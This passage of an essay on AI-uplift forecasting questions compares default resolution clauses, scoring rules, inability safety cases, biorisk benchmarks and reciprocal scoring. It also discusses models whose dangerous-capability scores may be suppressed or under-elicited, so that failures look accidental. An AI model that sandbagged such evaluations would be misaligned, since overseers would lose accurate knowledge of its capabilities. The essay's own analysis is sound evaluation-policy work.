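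The clause also affects who looks like a good forecaster. Suppose a believer in uplift gives 20% to shown and 4% to excluded, a sceptic gives 4% to shown and 20% to excluded, and both give 76% to undetermined. If the evidence does turn out to be inconclusive, their Brier scores (lower is better) are:

| Clause | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Default No | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| Default Yes | 0.002 | 0.040 |
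| Default annulment | No score | No score |
| Three outcomes | 0.099 | 0.099 |

When the evidence is inconclusive, a default of No favours the sceptic and a default of Yes favours the believer, even though nobody has learned which of them was right about uplift. A platform with many such questions could build up a track record that mostly reflects its choice of default. With a third outcome for inconclusive evidence, the two get equal scores, and both still get credit for expecting that result. This is a good reason to prefer three outcomes where the platform allows them.

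### Arguing that a model is unable to help

A default of Yes makes sense only if someone could exclude uplift in practice. A large trial is one way to do that. *Safety case template for frontier AI* describes another for hacking, called an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model couldn't give attackers unacceptable help even without safeguards.

The developer starts by listing ways the model could contribute to harm and tests the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. The technical non-expert in the template's main example might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. A cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up, has one to three years of professional experience.

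Testers can't attack real power stations, so they use proxy tasks, which are easier to run and should predict success in a real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. The developer also needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score using only internet search, because the pass mark is supposed to separate these two skill levels.

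Testers should match their elicitation effort to the attacker's sophistication. For sophisticated attackers, they should use the best known methods, including tools and further training, and keep improving them until the model's failures no longer look accidental and more work brings little gain. They should document their work, and independent reviewers should check the report and the transcripts.

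Someone may still have a better method that they haven't published, so the template recommends conservative thresholds. For example, if apprentices solve 40% of the tasks and better elicitation might add 15 percentage points, the developer could require the model to score below 25%. (These figures are invented.)

The template also lists objections that could defeat the argument, and leaves several of them open:

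- Commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly.
- Total scores may hide abilities that become dangerous in combination.
- Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list may be incomplete.
- A hostile state may have private data that would train the model better than the testers' data did.
- Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet. The developer has to watch for them after release, but harm may come faster than the response, and companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

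A forecasting question can avoid some of these objections by covering only amateurs and known kinds of attack. The choice of tasks remains a problem, so the criteria should require someone other than the developer to approve the tasks.

The template treats each claim in the argument as either true or false, and suggests that later versions attach probabilities. If an argument depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99% sure of each claim. A clause that requires "95% confidence" should therefore specify whether this applies to one test result or to the whole argument.

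Reviewers also have to understand what they are approving. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce safety arguments that look coherent but that no human really understands. They propose that the decision-maker show they can explain and challenge the argument, and list what they don't understand. They tried the method on two scenarios and designed tests of understanding, but haven't yet given the tests to anyone. A question that resolves No when a reviewer accepts an inability argument could at least require the reviewer to publish their reasons.

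For some models, such as GPT-6 Astra after its successful attacks on hardened software, no honest developer could make this argument.

### When a failed benchmark is enough

In biology, a benchmark can sometimes do the same job more cheaply. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that if a model does badly and clearly lacks the necessary knowledge, even after testers have properly drawn out its abilities, we can be more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding danger. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, whereas a large enough laboratory trial costs millions.

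Failing a benchmark is weaker evidence against uplift when models that provide uplift often fail it too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a model provides uplift, that models with uplift fail the benchmark 5% of the time, and that models without it fail 60% of the time. A failure then lowers the forecaster's estimate from 30% to about 3%. If poor elicitation makes models with uplift fail 30% of the time, the same result lowers the estimate only to about 18%. SecureBio similarly warns that a rule-out is only as good as the elicitation behind it, and adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly suspecting a harmless one.

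A failure is also weak evidence about steps that the benchmark doesn't cover. A model that can't troubleshoot virus cultures might still be useful to someone who already knows how to do that but needs help assembling DNA.

The main objection is that leading models now pass most of these benchmarks. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models had saturated two of the three public tests that companies used most. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By September 2026, Astra had also exceeded OpenAI's threshold on its virology troubleshooting test. Ho and Berg accept that a poor score is reassuring but call a good one "highly ambiguous". In the example above, a pass would raise the forecaster's estimate from 30% to about 50%. Once nearly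 every model passes, whether or not it provides uplift, a pass barely changes the estimate.

A model's failure on benchmarks is therefore a realistic way to exclude uplift from small or specialised models, but not from the strongest ones. Harder benchmarks that are closer to real laboratory work could change this. SecureBio suggests using uplift trials to find where a model's advice was inadequate, then building benchmark tasks around those points. If scores on these tasks reliably tracked uplift, one expensive trial could help researchers judge many later models.

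### Who should bear the burden?

There is a good case for making developers prove that a model is safe. They have versions of it without safeguards, records of how people use it, and the money to test it. They also profit from the release, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. The advocacy group TechEquity takes this position on AI harms in general, in a passage quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that developers in other high-risk industries commonly have to show that risk is below an acceptable level.

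The objection to a default of Yes is that the standard for No may be impossible to meet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concedes that researchers can't yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. It also cites an earlier Anthropic policy, which described affirmative evidence of a model's safety as "generally not possible today". If a question resolves Yes by default and nobody can meet the standard for No, every informed forecaster should report 100%, whatever they believe about the model.

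California legislators faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an early version would have required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. The definition of a hazardous capability resembled uplift because it covered mass-casualty weapons and other severe harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. In making this determination, developers would have had to leave a safety margin and allow for later modifications by others.

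Industry groups called this a catch-22, arguing that a developer would have to test a model before being allowed to train it. The Senate committee replied that they had misread the bill. A developer who couldn't exclude the danger could still train the model after putting in place security measures, a shutdown mechanism and a testing plan. The committee also expected that most developers couldn't exclude the danger before training. That is acceptable in a law meant to trigger safeguards, but a forecasting question with the same standard would resolve Yes for nearly every model, so its forecasts would do little to identify the dangerous ones.

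The bill did offer one attainable route to an exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that a developer could argue a planned model would be strictly weaker than an existing one that either had an exemption or was outside the bill's scope and obviously lacked hazardous capabilities. A question writer could use the same rule for weaker models, but it doesn't help with a model that is stronger than all earlier ones.

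In June 2024, the Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, arguing that a bill based on the inherent risk of very large models shouldn't fully exempt some of them. The standard later became "reasonable care", under which nobody has to prove anything, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

A writer who wants a default of Yes can check that the standard for No is achievable by describing a result that would meet it and estimating the cost. "A trial with about 620 people per group and an upper limit below two" is achievable, although it would be expensive, whereas no result the writer could describe would meet "conclusive evidence that the model cannot help attackers". The same check applies to a default of No, because a writer can make uplift impossible to show by requiring, for example, proof from a real attack.

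### A safety decision and a forecast can have different burdens

A safety decision should weigh the harm each possible mistake would do, so a company can reasonably add safeguards as a precaution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted a passage saying that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

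Different measures can also need different amounts of evidence. The early version of SB 1047 required less evidence of danger for adding safeguards, the less burdensome measure, than for withholding a model. A developer had to add safeguards if it couldn't exclude the danger, but it had to withhold the model only if an unreasonable risk remained.

A forecast, by contrast, is meant to give probabilities that people can use even if they weigh errors differently. If the question writer builds caution into the answer, readers who add their own caution will count it twice. Suppose a government would withdraw a popular model only if the chance of uplift were above 75%. The forecaster in the example puts that chance at 60%, so the government should leave the model available. A minister who mistook the 90% forecast on a question that defaults to Yes for the chance of uplift would withdraw it.

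The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a cheap safeguard is worthwhile whenever the chance of uplift is above 20%, a minister who mistook the default No forecast of 14% for that chance would reject the safeguard, even though the forecaster puts the chance of uplift at 60%. A government can therefore place the burden of proof on developers in its rules while using forecasting questions that place it on neither side.

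### Who gains when nobody tests?

A clause that resolves the question to No when evidence is inconclusive can also reward people for avoiding evidence. A developer who wants a reassuring answer gains from running no test or a small one, and from keeping a worrying result private, because silence would count the same as a careful trial that excluded uplift. Ho and Berg argue that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find. They reviewed eight companies in June 2025 and found no published information on biological risk testing from four of them: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

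If a question resolves Yes by default, the developer has a reason to test. A very small trial wouldn't help the developer, because its confidence interval would be too wide to exclude uplift. A large trial could still mislead if the participants barely knew how to use the model, since it could produce a narrow interval around no effect. SecureBio also worries that a company could suppress a model's score on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability grows. A good exclusion standard therefore needs independent testers, minimum requirements for elicitation, and a large enough sample. The default also gives anyone who wants a Yes a reason to delay the trial or dispute its methods.

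If questions are annulled by default, a developer can stop one from being scored by withholding the result. Selective publication also shifts the forecast. If developers publish only half of the trials that show a doubling but all of those that exclude one, the forecast in the example falls from 58% to 7/17, or 41%. Developers can remove most of this problem by promising, before a trial starts, to publish its result.

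Adding an "inconclusive" outcome keeps a lack of reported results from counting as evidence for either side, but it doesn't make anyone run a test. Few companies would change their testing because of a forecasting platform. The incentives that resolution rules create would matter more if governments or insurers began to base decisions on how the questions resolve.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

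Sometimes no trial is likely, but a government still wants an estimate of uplift. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that will never be resolved. The organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams and score each person by how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and report honestly should do the same, because their best guess at the truth is also their best guess at that median.

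Karger and colleagues tested the idea on ten questions that did have answers, such as future COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. They told the first group that its forecasts would be scored against the real outcomes, the second that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that its forecasts wouldn't be scored. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. When the scoring used five percentiles instead of only the median, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

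This evidence is encouraging but indirect. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the superforecasters were themselves competing to predict the real outcomes. This gave the panel a reason to be accurate that two teams scored only against each other would not have.

Reciprocal scoring can also avoid a weakness of default annulment. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die if a government requires masks. Forecasters may give a high number even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe. Forecasts of uplift may be high for the same reason if funders pay for trials only when a model looks dangerous. Asking what would happen if the policy began immediately avoids this problem. For uplift, the question could be "If researchers started this trial tomorrow,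 what ratio would it find?" With reciprocal scoring, forecasters can receive a score even if nobody runs the trial.

The most serious weakness is that the scoring doesn't penalize an error both teams share. If the 2025 laboratory trial had never happened, and the other team's median for the group with models had matched the 27% in Parry and colleagues' survey, a forecaster who said 27% would have received a perfect score, while one who said 5%, close to what the trial actually found, would have scored very badly.

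Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who has seen a company's unpublished test results would do best to ignore them if the other team hasn't seen them. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This helps when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when it is in a confidential report. Forecasters might also put in little effort or collude with friends on the other team, although organisers can reduce both risks by monitoring discussions and keeping team membership secret.

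*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, in a long-run tournament on existential risks, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Their estimates are not necessarily more accurate, because these participants may have had better judgement in general or may only have understood their fellow participants better. Organisers can partly test judgement by also giving the same teams some questions that facts will settle, such as the success rates in a trial already under way. If both teams miss in the same direction, readers should be more cautious about their estimates on questions that nobody can check.
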